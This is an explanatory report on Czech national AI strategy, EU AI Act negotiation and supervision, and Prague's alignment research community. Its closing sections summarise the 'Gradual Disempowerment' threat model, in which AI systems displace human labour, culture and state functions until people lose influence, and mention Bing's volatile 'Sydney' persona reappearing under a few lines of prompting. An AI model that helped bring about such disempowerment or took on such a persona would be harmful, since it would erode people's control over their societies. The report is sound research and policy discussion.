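# Czechia's AI strategy and Prague's alignment research community

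## The national AI strategies and the institutions behind them

Czechia has two largely separate efforts in artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2019, ministries, technical universities and business associations have worked under a national strategy to spread AI through the economy and the civil service. A small community in Prague, including the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University, studies how advanced AI could go wrong and how to make AI systems pursue what people intend and value, a field called AI alignment. Many alignment researchers around the world came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Czech officials instead take the European Union's AI Act as their point of reference. The regulation applies directly in all member states and puts stricter duties on AI systems that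 pose more risk.

The Ministry of Industry and Trade (MPO, from its Czech name) writes and coordinates the strategy. It has done so twice.

### The strategy of 2019

The Czech government (Vláda ČR) approved its first AI strategy on 6 May 2019, according to an announcement at the time by CzechInvest, the state investment agency. Andrej Babiš, prime minister then and again now, wrote the opening vision of the strategy, *Národní strategie umělé inteligence v České republice* (2019), under the heading "Czechia, land of robots", a reference to the writer Karel Čapek, who introduced the word "robot" in 1920. Babiš wanted the country to be a model for Europe in automation by the second half of 2022, when it would hold the presidency of the Council of the EU.

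The strategy took much of its timing and structure from the European Commission's Coordinated Plan on AI of December 2018, in which the Commission asked member states for national strategies by mid-2019. The ministry modelled the strategy's seven chapters on that plan, partly so that Czech applicants could draw on EU programmes between 2021 and 2027. Each chapter had a lead ministry, a partner body and goals for 2021, 2027 and 2035.

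The ministry wanted Prague to have a European centre of excellence for AI research by 2021, one of four that CzechInvest said Europe was planning. It also wanted a European testing centre for advanced manufacturing or transport, a set of digital innovation hubs to bring research into firms, and a doctoral programme in AI taught in English. On jobs, the education chapter cites an estimate that technology could replace some of the skills, mostly routine ones, of 1.3 million Czech employees within five years and of almost 3.4 million within thirty.

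At the turn of 2022 and 2023 the ministry reviewed the results with the bodies responsible for each chapter, and published the count in the successor document, Vláda ČR's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence České republiky 2030*. Of 177 goals, the state had met 49, was working on 93 and had not carried out 35. The 90 goals with a 2021 deadline are a fairer test, because their deadline had passed. Of these, 39 were complete, 38 were under way and 13 had not been carried out. Work on the labour market and education went best, while law and ethics had the most goals not carried out. These figures are probably somewhat generous, because the responsible bodies helped grade their own work and "under way" can cover almost any amount of progress.

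Parts of the original plan arrived late. Six digital innovation hubs began work in 2023, and three Czech universities joined a European testing facility for manufacturing. The Prague centre was meant to concentrate research, but in 2024 the government was proposing a "national virtual AI centre". *National artificial intelligence strategy of the Czech Republic*, a record kept by Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, marks the 2019 strategy as "completed" in 2024. That label is more accurate for the document, which had a successor by then, than for its goals.

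### The strategy to 2030

Petr Fiala's government approved the successor strategy in July 2024, and CzechTrade's *Czechia as a technological leader in AI* (2024) reported this in English on 26 July. The ministry said a rewrite was needed mainly because the technology was developing quickly and international rules were growing, above all the AI Act. Its public consultation in the summer of 2023 drew 517 respondents, and in February 2024 it heard from officials of the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom about their policies.

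The new strategy again has seven areas, though not the same seven, and the ministry handed some of its former territory to others.

| Subject | Lead body in 2019 | Lead body since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | MPO | Research, Development and Innovation Council |
| Funding and investment | MPO | no separate area |
| Industry and business | MPO | MPO |
| Public administration | MPO, together with industry | Ministry of the Interior |
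| Education | Ministry of Education | Ministry of Education |
| Labour market | Ministry of Labour | Ministry of Labour |
| Law and ethics | Office of the Government | Office of the Government |
| Security | Office of the Government, together with law and ethics | National Cyber and Information Security Agency, with MPO |
| International cooperation | Office of the Government | no separate area |

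The seven areas contain 29 goals, each with a list of general "typical measures", such as supporting research infrastructure or retraining adults. Before a measure can be carried out, it has to enter an action plan, which names a specific project, the institution responsible and the source of the money. The AI Committee, a standing advisory body under MPO, decides which projects enter the plan, and the cabinet then approves the plan as part of its wider digital programme. A senior ministry official chairs the committee, which must meet at least twice a year. Ministries, research funders and business associations are voting members, and bodies such as the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence attend as permanent guests without a vote.

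### Action plans and money

The strategy by itself therefore commits nobody to spend anything, and there is little record of action plans. *National AI Strategy of the Czech Republic 2030*, an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), links to no action plan and mentions only the one for 2025, which the Czech side was waiting to have approved. It is unclear whether the cabinet later approved that plan.

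The largest sum linked to the strategy is CZK 19 billion, or about EUR 754 million. It appears in the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note based on a survey and interviews from 2024. The OECD writes that AI funding flows through "an action plan", but this refers to the Strategic Plan for the Digitalization of Czechia by 2030, which the government issued in 2023, and not to the AI action plan. The CZK 19 billion covers all digitalisation projects active under the Strategic Plan in 2025, and the OECD gives no breakdown that would show AI's share. The policy database contains a separate estimate for the AI strategy of about EUR 125 million a year, a sixth of the larger figure, also with no account of what it includes.

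The Technology Centre Prague, an analytical organisation, used the state's register of research projects to count CZK 11.44 billion in public money for AI-related projects since 2017. According to the Czech government, only about CZK 2 billion of this went to basic research in AI and a similar amount to applied research. The rest went to projects with another main purpose. The OECD puts the number of projects at 847 and annual public spending on AI research and development at CZK 1.2 to 1.3 billion between 2021 and 2023.

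In its own strategy, the government called this support insufficient, warned of a rapid loss of research potential, and conceded that the country had no programme specifically for AI research. MPO responded with TWIST, a programme worth CZK 5 billion from 2025 to 2031, whose first call went to AI. But TWIST also has to fund quantum technology and semiconductors, so if the ministry spreads the money evenly over the years, the three fields will share some CZK 700 million a year. CzechTrade's *Artificial Intelligence* puts private investment in AI projects at more than CZK 14.5 billion in 2024 alone, which exceeds all the public support the Technology Centre counted for the period since 2017.

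### Safety in the two strategies

In the Czech texts, the word *bezpečnost* can mean either safety (a system does no harm) or security (nobody can attack or misuse it). In 2019 Babiš promised AI that would be "above all safe and responsible", and his examples were driverless cars, robots and autonomous weapons, where people encounter intelligent machines. The chapter on law and ethics turned this promise into tasks for officials, who were to analyse who is liable when a system that keeps learning causes damage, consider whether to make insurance compulsory, and propose certificates for the cybersecurity of AI products. The Czech government also set a goal for 2027 that remains relevant: a platform of experts from several disciplines to develop methods for checking how AI affects the security and resilience of critical systems, and standards for evaluating AI systems objectively.

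The 2019 strategy follows the EU's ethics guidelines and its idea of "human-centric" AI, with an emphasis on privacy and preventing discrimination. The government planned a forum with the Institute of State and Law to keep legal and ethical rules under review, and an AI Observatory and Forum started in 2020. None of the strategy's seven chapters discusses AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, or people losing control of such systems.

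The 2024 Czech strategy covers that debate in its chapter on the international context, which describes the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, the resulting Bletchley Declaration, and the risks of "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general ones. Very little of this appears in the strategy's analysis of Czechia's own position. It lists ten threats to the country's AI sector, including emigration of talent, paperwork from EU law, inequality, harm to human rights and energy use. Only one of the ten mentions advanced AI, and the concern there is that companies outside the EU are developing it.

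The strategy's new security area follows the same pattern. It aims for high standards of cybersecurity and low economic vulnerability. The strategy does distinguish a system's safety in operation from its protection against attack. It explains that AI is new in that an attacker can change a system's decisions by tampering with the data or the model, and that small deviations in the input can produce large errors in the output. Otherwise, according to the strategy, AI systems are no different from conventional IT in this respect. The goal of low economic vulnerability concerns supply chains, investors from risky countries and leaks of know-how. In the research area, the strategy calls for professorial "AI Chairs", more computing power, models suited to Czech and stable funding for AI in cybersecurity. None of its measures for research infrastructure, scientists or funding concerns alignment.

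The 2024 text goes further than its predecessor on rights. Vláda ČR distinguishes human rights, which legally bind the state, from ethics, which it treats as a guide, and warns that every party can consider its own conduct ethical while individuals still lack effective protection. It asks for enough staff and money to supervise the AI Act, and lists the civil service's shortage of experts for this work among the country's weaknesses. Its survey of non-profit organisations in Czech AI includes groups for women in technology and a project for schools, but no alignment organisation.

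### CIIRC and prg.ai

The Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC) is one of two Prague institutions that matter more than most in making this policy. Vladimír Mařík founded it in 2013, and it is part of the Czech Technical University in Prague. It aims to connect academic research in AI and robotics with industry, and the OECD records about CZK 500 million of funding for it.

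CIIRC is best known for its work on industrial production. It takes part in RICAIP, a research centre with CZK 1.22 billion in funding that links experimental production lines ("testbeds") in Prague, Brno and Saarbrücken, Germany. Researchers there study how to split a factory's work into modules and distribute it over several sites, with AI helping to adapt production to demand. The Technical University is one of the three Czech members of AI-MATTERS, the European testing facility for manufacturing, where firms test in realistic conditions what has already worked in a laboratory. It also runs one of the digital innovation hubs, which offers smaller companies and public bodies advice, training and access to computing.

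An appendix to the 2019 strategy counts 366 people at the Technical University in AI and closely related research, equal to about 225 full-time posts, out of 678 in the country. The Technical University, Charles University and the University of Economics, all in Prague, together held 323 of those posts, nearly half. The survey sorted the researchers by method and by field of application. Its headings included security and defence, with 26 posts, but not the safety of AI itself.

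The other institution, prg.ai, is a non-profit association that connects Prague's universities with firms and public bodies. Since 2020 it has run the prg.ai Minor, a joint programme with the city's universities in which students of any discipline can learn the foundations of AI and meet technology companies. It also organises events and helps companies, schools and offices adopt AI. In May 2023 it held two round tables with the Aspen Institute, in cooperation with MPO, on what the state should support in AI, and the results contributed to the 2024 strategy. In June 2024 it set up a Czech National AI Platform with its counterpart in Brno and others. The regional networks prg.ai and Brno.AI are also among the permanent guests of the AI Committee.

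Prague's AI firms include start-ups such as Rossum and Resistant AI and the Czech offices of large foreign companies. CzechTrade reports that more than 11% of companies nationwide use AI, including over 40% of large ones. The Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2023, had more than 240 member companies by late 2024.

### The commissioner and the Government Council for AI

Both institutions now have direct access to government. Lukáš Kačena, a former director of prg.ai, is the government's commissioner for AI and works from MPO. In *AI jako priorita vlády*, a set of slides from 23 March, Kačena (2026) described the job as coordinating AI policy across ministries, from the strategy and legislation to research support and public communication. He also wrote that support for AI research is weak, talent leaves, companies and the state are slow to adopt AI, and the country depends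 on foreign technology.

His slides propose economic remedies, including easier visas for specialists, vouchers for pilot projects on an Irish model, employee share schemes in 2026 and a start-up law in 2027. He also proposes a central store of AI models and code for government offices to share, and wants to apply the AI Act with as little bureaucracy as possible. The opening slide mentions security alongside European sovereignty and American "big tech", but his priorities do not include research on the safety of AI systems.

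On 9 November 2026 the cabinet created a Government Council for AI. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Je to velké téma, říká o AI Babiš a založí Radu vlády* (2026), Babiš credited the initiative to Mařík. Kačena has said it was also inspired by a meeting in the spring with Singapore's ambassador, who praised his own country's AI council. Babiš chairs the council as prime minister. Karel Havlíček, the minister of industry and trade, is first deputy chair, and Kačena is executive deputy chair. Babiš and Havlíček also signed the forewords of the 2019 strategy.

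The council is to coordinate work on the national AI strategy and prepare major decisions for the cabinet. Its focus is the use of AI in public administration and in companies, especially small firms and start-ups. MPO runs it within its existing budget, and members are unpaid. On the same day, the cabinet approved a bill that would make the Czech Telecommunication Office the main supervisor under the AI Act.

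Brejlová, in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák*, names six members besides the leadership:

- Michal Pěchouček, rector of the Czech Technical University
- Jan Hajič, who leads OpenEuroLLM, a European language-model project
- Klára Jelínková, a vice-president of Harvard University
- Vladimír Mařík, founder of CIIRC
- Ondřej Vlček, founder of the company Aisle
- Martin Rehák, founder of Resistant AI

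She adds that the council also includes other people from universities and business, but she doesn't name them. None of the six holds a post in alignment research, though the Prague alignment community may be represented among the unnamed members. Babiš said that the council was about Europe's competitiveness and the safety or security of AI (the Czech word *bezpečnost* can mean either), but the tasks the ministry announced don't include safety.

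Members can take their proposals straight to Kačena, selected ministers or the prime minister, which Kačena expects to save time. This ranks their body above the AI Committee, whose chair comes from the ministry's staff. But the committee still meets, and the 2024 strategy had already given it the same job of coordinating that strategy. The division of work between the two bodies seems unsettled.

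Lukáš Benzl, director of the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, told the press that the council makes sense mainly if it helps turn the strategy into concrete steps. The fate of the 2021 goals and the wait for the 2025 action plan support his point. His concern, though, is with companies that adopt AI too slowly, and he asked the government not to treat AI only as a matter of regulation.

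The state's most tangible plans are for computing power. Czechia has an AI Factory, one of the EU-backed centres that give researchers and firms supercomputer time and technical help. It also wants an AI Gigafactory, a much larger facility of the kind needed to train the most advanced models. České Radiokomunikace, a telecommunications company, is bidding for that project, and the cabinet approved support for it in 2026. The AI Committee's agenda on 1 December included the AI Factory, the Gigafactory, the new council and preparations for testing AI products under supervision, according to the ministry's account Průmysl a obchod ČR (2026).

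## The EU AI Act, from the Czech presidency to national supervision

In the second half of 2022 Czechia held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate European laws. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Portugal, Slovenia and France had each led talks on it. Czechia's task was to get the member states to agree on a general approach, the common position that the Council takes into negotiations with the European Parliament.

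### The general approach of 2022

Czech officials began with a policy debate on 5 July and wrote four versions of the text in under five months. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note that accompanied the last version, records that the member states' ambassadors agreed unanimously on 18 November to send that version to ministers. The ministers adopted it on 6 December. According to a short Czech briefing by I-STAR, the government wanted a narrower definition of AI and a shorter list of high-risk systems, so that the rules would not be too strict.

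Czechia got the narrower definition of AI. The Council limited the term to systems developed through machine learning or "logic- and knowledge-based" methods, because it wanted clear criteria for telling AI from ordinary software. The final law, adopted in 2024, instead bases its definition on a system's ability to infer from its inputs how to produce an output. Its explanatory recitals list the Council's two families of methods as examples of how a system can do this.

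The Council removed three uses from the high-risk list (police detection of deepfakes, crime analytics and checks on travel documents) and added two (critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance). A more important change was a second test, which would exempt a listed system from the high-risk duties if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and so unlikely to cause serious harm. An earlier Czech draft, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*, would also have applied those duties to any listed system whose output took effect without a person having to validate it.

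The presidency reasoned that the list alone would capture systems unlikely to violate fundamental rights. The test's weakness is that a formally accessory score can still decide the outcome, for example when a clerk with hundreds of files follows it every time. The final law keeps the second test but makes it more concrete. It exempts a listed system that performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, among other cases, but never one that profiles people.

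The Council also extended the Commission's proposed ban on social scoring by public authorities to cover private companies. It extended protection against manipulative AI to people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. Both changes are in the final law.

The Council wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can serve many different purposes, but only after the Commission had specified how in a later act, following a consultation and an impact assessment. Its stated reason was that member states would "keep the final say". ChatGPT came out a week before the ministers voted. The law negotiated with Parliament instead has a separate chapter with direct duties for developers of general-purpose models.

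The AI Act did keep the exclusion for national security, defence and military uses. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes the exclusion to the wishes of a number of member states. The drawback is that the Act imposes no obligations on an AI system used only for national security, even if the same system would be high-risk when used by the police.

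In the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitalisation, called the result a "delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights. BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of employers' associations, praised the work on the definition and on high-risk systems, but was still "gravely troubled" by the law's overall direction and thought the Council could have done more with more time. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), considered the text broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's. That seems right for the law's scope and the lower caps on fines for small firms, but less so for the wider bans and the new right for anyone to complain to a supervisor about a breach.

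### The AI Omnibus and the Czech part in it

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. I-STAR reports that the Czech government proposed postponing selected duties by two years, until firms had enough guidance and support, and that the other member states rejected the proposal.

The idea came back within a year, when Jan Kavalírek, then the government's AI commissioner, submitted a proposal for a delay to the Council on 6 June 2025 and gradually won over other countries, according to Sedlák's *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, an amendment to delay and ease parts of the AI Act. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It took effect in late July, days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start.

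The high-risk duties now have fixed start dates, which the European Parliament gives as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component. The delay is 16 months for the first group and a year for the second. Some Czech reports, including one from November 2026, still give the original date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk rules.

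| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for naming national supervisors |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI; enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or of children; machine-readable marking of output from older generative systems |
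| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national regulatory sandboxes |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products |

Czechia probably did much to put the delay on the agenda, and other countries then decided what form it took. Sedlák considers the delay largely Czech work, and the Confederation of Industry (Svaz průmyslu) likewise writes in *Digitální omnibus* (2025) that the Commission met a key Czech demand. But much of this account comes from people with a stake in it. Kavalírek was describing his own success, and the confederation had lobbied for the change. The demand was also only half met. Czechia wanted the duties to wait until technical standards were available, but the final law sets calendar dates, which Denmark and Ireland preferred, as their remarks in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second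 Presidency compromise text* (2026) show.

The main argument for the delay was that firms would otherwise have to comply without knowing how. Technical standards turn a general duty, such as using good-quality data, into something an engineer can check, and these standards were late. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, give two reasons for the delay: the late standards and the slow creation of supervisory bodies in the member states. Svaz průmyslu warned of costly compliance work done "blind". Kavalírek argued that nobody should risk a penalty for failing to meet requirements when the infrastructure for them did not exist.

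That last argument is a little awkward coming from Czechia, which was itself late in setting up its supervisors. One argument against the delay is that a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2027 will have no claim to the safeguards that the AI Act promised from August 2026. According to the recitals, the changes should not reduce the level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with a 16-month delay to the strictest protections. Firms that had prepared for the first deadline also paid for compliance earlier than they needed to. Denmark supported the delay but objected to postponing the official guidance too, which it wanted at least six months before the duties start.

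### The national law

The AI Act binds Czech firms directly, but each state has to settle who supervises them, how proceedings run and how penalties are imposed. Czechia therefore still needs its own law, as the lawyer Preuss (2026) explains in *The Czech draft law on artificial intelligence (AI)*. Until it passes one, nobody in the country can enforce the Act's duties.

Petr Fiala's government approved a plan for national supervision under the AI Act on 28 May 2025. According to *Vláda schválila klíčový dokument pro rozvoj i bezpečnost AI v Česku* (2025), a press release from the state standards office (ÚNMZ), the plan gives the main roles to MPO, the Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ), ÚNMZ and the Czech Agency for Standardisation. The EU deadline for naming supervisors was nine weeks later, on 2 August, but MPO did not have a draft law ready until September.

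Other ministries and offices commented on the draft until October 2025. Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026) reports that Andrej Babiš's cabinet inherited the bill after the change of government, that the government's Legislative Council discussed it in August 2026, and that MPO incorporated the changes from the Omnibus. The cabinet approved the bill on 9 November 2026 and created the Government Council for AI at the same meeting.

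The bill now has to pass parliament. It is probably still waiting for its first reading, since it was not among the 16 items on the proposed agenda for the lower house session that opened on 3 December (Poslanecká sněmovna, *Návrh pořadu 38. schůze*, 2026). Strong opposition looks unlikely, because the shadow government of ODS, Fiala's party, has promised to support measures that speed up the use of AI.

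MPO wants the law to take effect on the fifteenth day after its publication because, according to its explanatory report, the Commission could open infringement proceedings against Czechia for being late. During the Omnibus talks, Ireland asked the Council to consider a German suggestion of more time for naming supervisors, or a pause before such proceedings. MPO's warning suggests that Czechia cannot count on either.

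### Who supervises what

Under the bill, ČTÚ is the main supervisor. It checks whether companies and public bodies comply with the AI Act, imposes and collects fines, and serves as the single contact point for Brussels. Four other institutions have a part:

- The Czech National Bank supervises banks, insurers and the other institutions already under its watch.
- The Office for Personal Data Protection supervises a share of its own.
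- The standards office (ÚNMZ) checks the assessment bodies, which are companies that test whether an AI system meets the requirements.
- The Czech Agency for Standardisation runs the regulatory sandbox.

The AI Act limits how Czechia can divide supervision among its authorities. For certain high-risk systems in policing, border control and the courts, the supervisor must be the state's data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. The Czech data protection office's role is therefore probably mainly in those fields.

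In the sandbox, a firm can test a new AI product under official supervision before putting it on the market. The general approach of 2022 already provided for tests in real conditions, and the final law allows them. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the supervisor's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it remains liable for damage to others. The original deadline for opening a sandbox was 2 August 2026. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new deadline as 2 August 2027, so Czechia is no longer late on this point.

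According to MPO, the bill will also let a supervisor ask a firm to correct a breach before opening proceedings, and if the firm does so, the supervisor will not open them. The supervisor does not have to offer this chance, so a firm cannot rely on it.

### A hiring tool in the system

Suppose a Czech company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. If the software only converted CVs into a common format, the company could argue that the software performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. But ranking people by their skills and likely performance is profiling, which the exemption does not cover.

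In December 2026 the company does not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. But if its product includes a chatbot that talks to candidates, it has had to make sure since 2 August that they know they are talking to a machine. Dolejš (2026), in *AI Act vstupuje do další fáze*, puts the maximum fine for breaking such transparency rules at EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act applies the lower amount to small and medium-sized firms, so a company with a turnover of EUR 5 million would risk at most EUR 150,000. ČTÚ cannot fine anyone until the Czech law passes.

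Once the sandbox opens, the company can apply to test its ranking there, for instance to check whether it disadvantages women or older candidates. By 2 December 2027 the company must have a system for managing risks, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs and a way for a person to oversee and override the ranking. It then assesses its own product against these requirements, declares that the product conforms and registers it in an EU database. No outside assessment body takes part, because the AI Act requires one mainly for biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside testing, such as many medical devices. The standards office will therefore have little to do with hiring software.

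After that, supervision depends largely on complaints and inspections. A rejected candidate who suspects a breach can complain to ČTÚ, which can ask the company for its documentation. If the logs are missing, ČTÚ can first call on the company to fix this, and the matter may end there. If the company refuses, ČTÚ can open proceedings and impose a fine.

The employer that uses the software has duties too, such as assigning a competent person to oversee it and telling candidates about its use. If the employer is a ministry or another public body, the fine cannot exceed CZK 10 million, or roughly EUR 400,000. If the employer is a bank, ČTÚ would probably still supervise its use of the hiring software, because the AI Act makes financial supervisors responsible only for uses directly connected with financial services. The Czech National Bank would supervise a bank's software for deciding who gets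 a loan.

### The most capable models

The hiring company may well have built its product on a large language model from a foreign developer. ČTÚ can supervise the product, but the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, oversees the model developer's duties. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, respect copyright and keep technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results.

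Developers of the most capable models, which the AI Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous behaviour, including by simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU mentions control problems connected with "alignment with human intent" in the recitals on these models. These parts of the AI Act are closest to the work of Prague's alignment researchers, and no Czech office will enforce them.

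The Omnibus moved a little more supervision to Brussels. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over certain AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing*. ČTÚ is left mostly to supervise what firms and public bodies in Czechia build with AI and how they use it.

### Staff, money and disputes

ČTÚ opened its AI department before it had supervisory powers. Sedlák reports in *ČTÚ rozjíždí dohled nad umělou inteligencí, nové oddělení zahájilo provoz* that the department opened on 1 September 2026 with a head, Anna Hroudová, and three specialists whose experience includes law, technology and analysis. According to the bill's explanatory report, the office needs at least 24 posts in three new departments, so it started with about a sixth of the required staff. Recruiting the rest may be slow because the civil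 service is short of such experts.

The law as a whole is expected to cost more than CZK 207 million (about EUR 8 million) from 2026 to 2028, or about CZK 69 million a year across all the institutions involved, with corresponding sums in later years. The delay of the high-risk duties gives ČTÚ until December 2027 to build the expertise for its hardest work.

Hroudová had managed digital policy since 2021 at the Confederation of Industry, which campaigned for the delay. She knows the firms she will supervise and the problems they have with the rules, and Marek Ebert, who chairs ČTÚ's council, cited her knowledge of the field when she was chosen. The risk is that the office will see compliance mainly from the firms' side. Hroudová has said that supervision should focus on real risks and give firms as much certainty as possible about what is expected of them. In a leaflet, ČTÚ promises to be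 as accommodating and efficient as it can, and describes the AI Act as a necessary foundation, though not a cure for everything.

For now it can only advise. Louda (2026), in *Ode dneška vstupují v platnost nové regulace umělé inteligence*, reports its recommendations for the rules that took effect on 2 December. It advises providers of generative AI to check that their systems mark output in machine-readable form, and those whose systems can produce realistic images of people to check their safeguards against the newly banned material.

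Two disputes were still open when the bill went to the cabinet. The Office for Personal Data Protection questioned its role and said it would not get enough money for the new tasks. The National Cyber and Information Security Agency wanted to give opinions only on questions covered by its own legislation, which would leave ČTÚ to find expertise elsewhere for AI security problems outside those rules. It is unclear how the cabinet settled either dispute. The data protection dispute matters more for the public, because police and border systems can seriously harm people, and an office that doubts its mandate and budget may be slow to inspect them.

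## The Alignment of Complex Systems group and its research

The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) studies what happens when many people and many AI systems act together. Jan Kulveit co-founded it in 2022 at the Center for Theoretical Study, an interdisciplinary institute of Charles University, and leads it with Tomáš Gavenčiak. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, Kulveit has a doctorate in physics, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and has advised several governments, including the Czech one. Gavenčiak is a computer scientist with a background in algorithms and game theory.

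The Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists six contributors to this research: Kulveit, Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel, Nora Ammann and Marek Hudík. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was among the group's early funders. The group no longer recruits only for Prague. Its notice *ACS is hiring*, posted on an effective altruism forum, offered contracts of one to two years in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, with pay of $80,000 to $300,000.

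Much alignment research is about how to make a single model do what its developer intends. ACS starts from the worry that society could still go wrong even if developers succeed at this. For example, every firm could have an obedient AI manager that replaces staff to keep up with competitors. Each system would be doing its job, but people as a whole might lose much of their income and influence. To study such cases, the group borrows from machine learning, information theory, network theory and ecology.

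### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turned this worry into an argument about the economy, culture and the state. They consider a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They argue that today's systems do this fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to do the work. They think this need for human work matters more than deliberate steering, and is easier to overlook because no society has ever run without it.

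Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Firms pay people because they need their work, and that money gives firms a reason to make what people want. If AI does the work instead, people lose their wages and firms have less reason to serve them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved on to more complex ones, but AI could take over those as well. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose to faster competitors. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up the replacement.

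Culture has had a different safeguard. Ideas spread through people, so an idea that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with it. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and watch, a harmful idea can spread without depending on a healthy human community. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about it became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour even in another company's model.

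The state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and some of them can refuse orders. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies that also used AI for policing would be in a similar position, and elections could continue but have less and less influence on what it does.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread between the three systems through the same connections that might be expected to keep them in check, such as a state's regulation of a market. A company that profits from replacing people, for example, can use the money to lobby for favourable laws and influence public opinion. Even a sensible fix can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI profits, people can afford food again, but they depend on payments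 from a state that no longer needs their taxes.

People might grow richer in this process and lose only their influence. In the worse case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities, which the authors think could end in human extinction. All of this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or seeking power.

The oil comparison supports the claim that governments neglect people they do not need, but it does not show that decline is inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The argument also depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. If people are still needed in many jobs, they keep some bargaining power.

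### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to first measure the loss of human influence, for example through AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for people to understand. Governments could then tax revenue from AI, require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems' ownership of assets. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because firms would have a strong incentive to evade them and a country that imposed them could fall behind one that did not.

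"Gradual Disempowerment" also suggests ways to give people more influence, such as faster democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests. Its long-term proposal is a new field, "ecosystem alignment", which would study how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems responsive to human values. The paper concedes that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing human disempowerment.

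### A critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy in Prague, objects that Kulveit's group and others with similar scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and little public resistance to it. Jedlička argues that in their scenarios, each effect of AI reinforces the next and nothing counteracts them.

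Workers threatened by AI would probably resist it, as earlier workers resisted machines. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did so from 1830 to 1834. American screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička can imagine a bloc of people who live off the AI industry opposing a bloc of people it has displaced.

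Countries also differ. The EU's job protection and social security may soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore considers the "global and permanent" loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe less likely than a split into several paths. The most serious disruption, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", might even come early, from what people do because they expect very advanced AI.

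The objection is only partly fair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which does ask whether people would notice and resist. It answers that competition would displace those who held out, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect. Its remedies would also make little sense unless people could act together. The machine-breakers are an awkward example for Jedlička too, who admits that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

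But the answer about surveillance is incomplete, because people can organise while the state still depends on human police and taxpayers, and the first large job losses may come well before that dependence ends. Jedlička's critique therefore makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely. It is less informative about whether the resistance would succeed, and a violent conflict over AI would itself be dangerous.

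### Do AI systems favour text written by AI?

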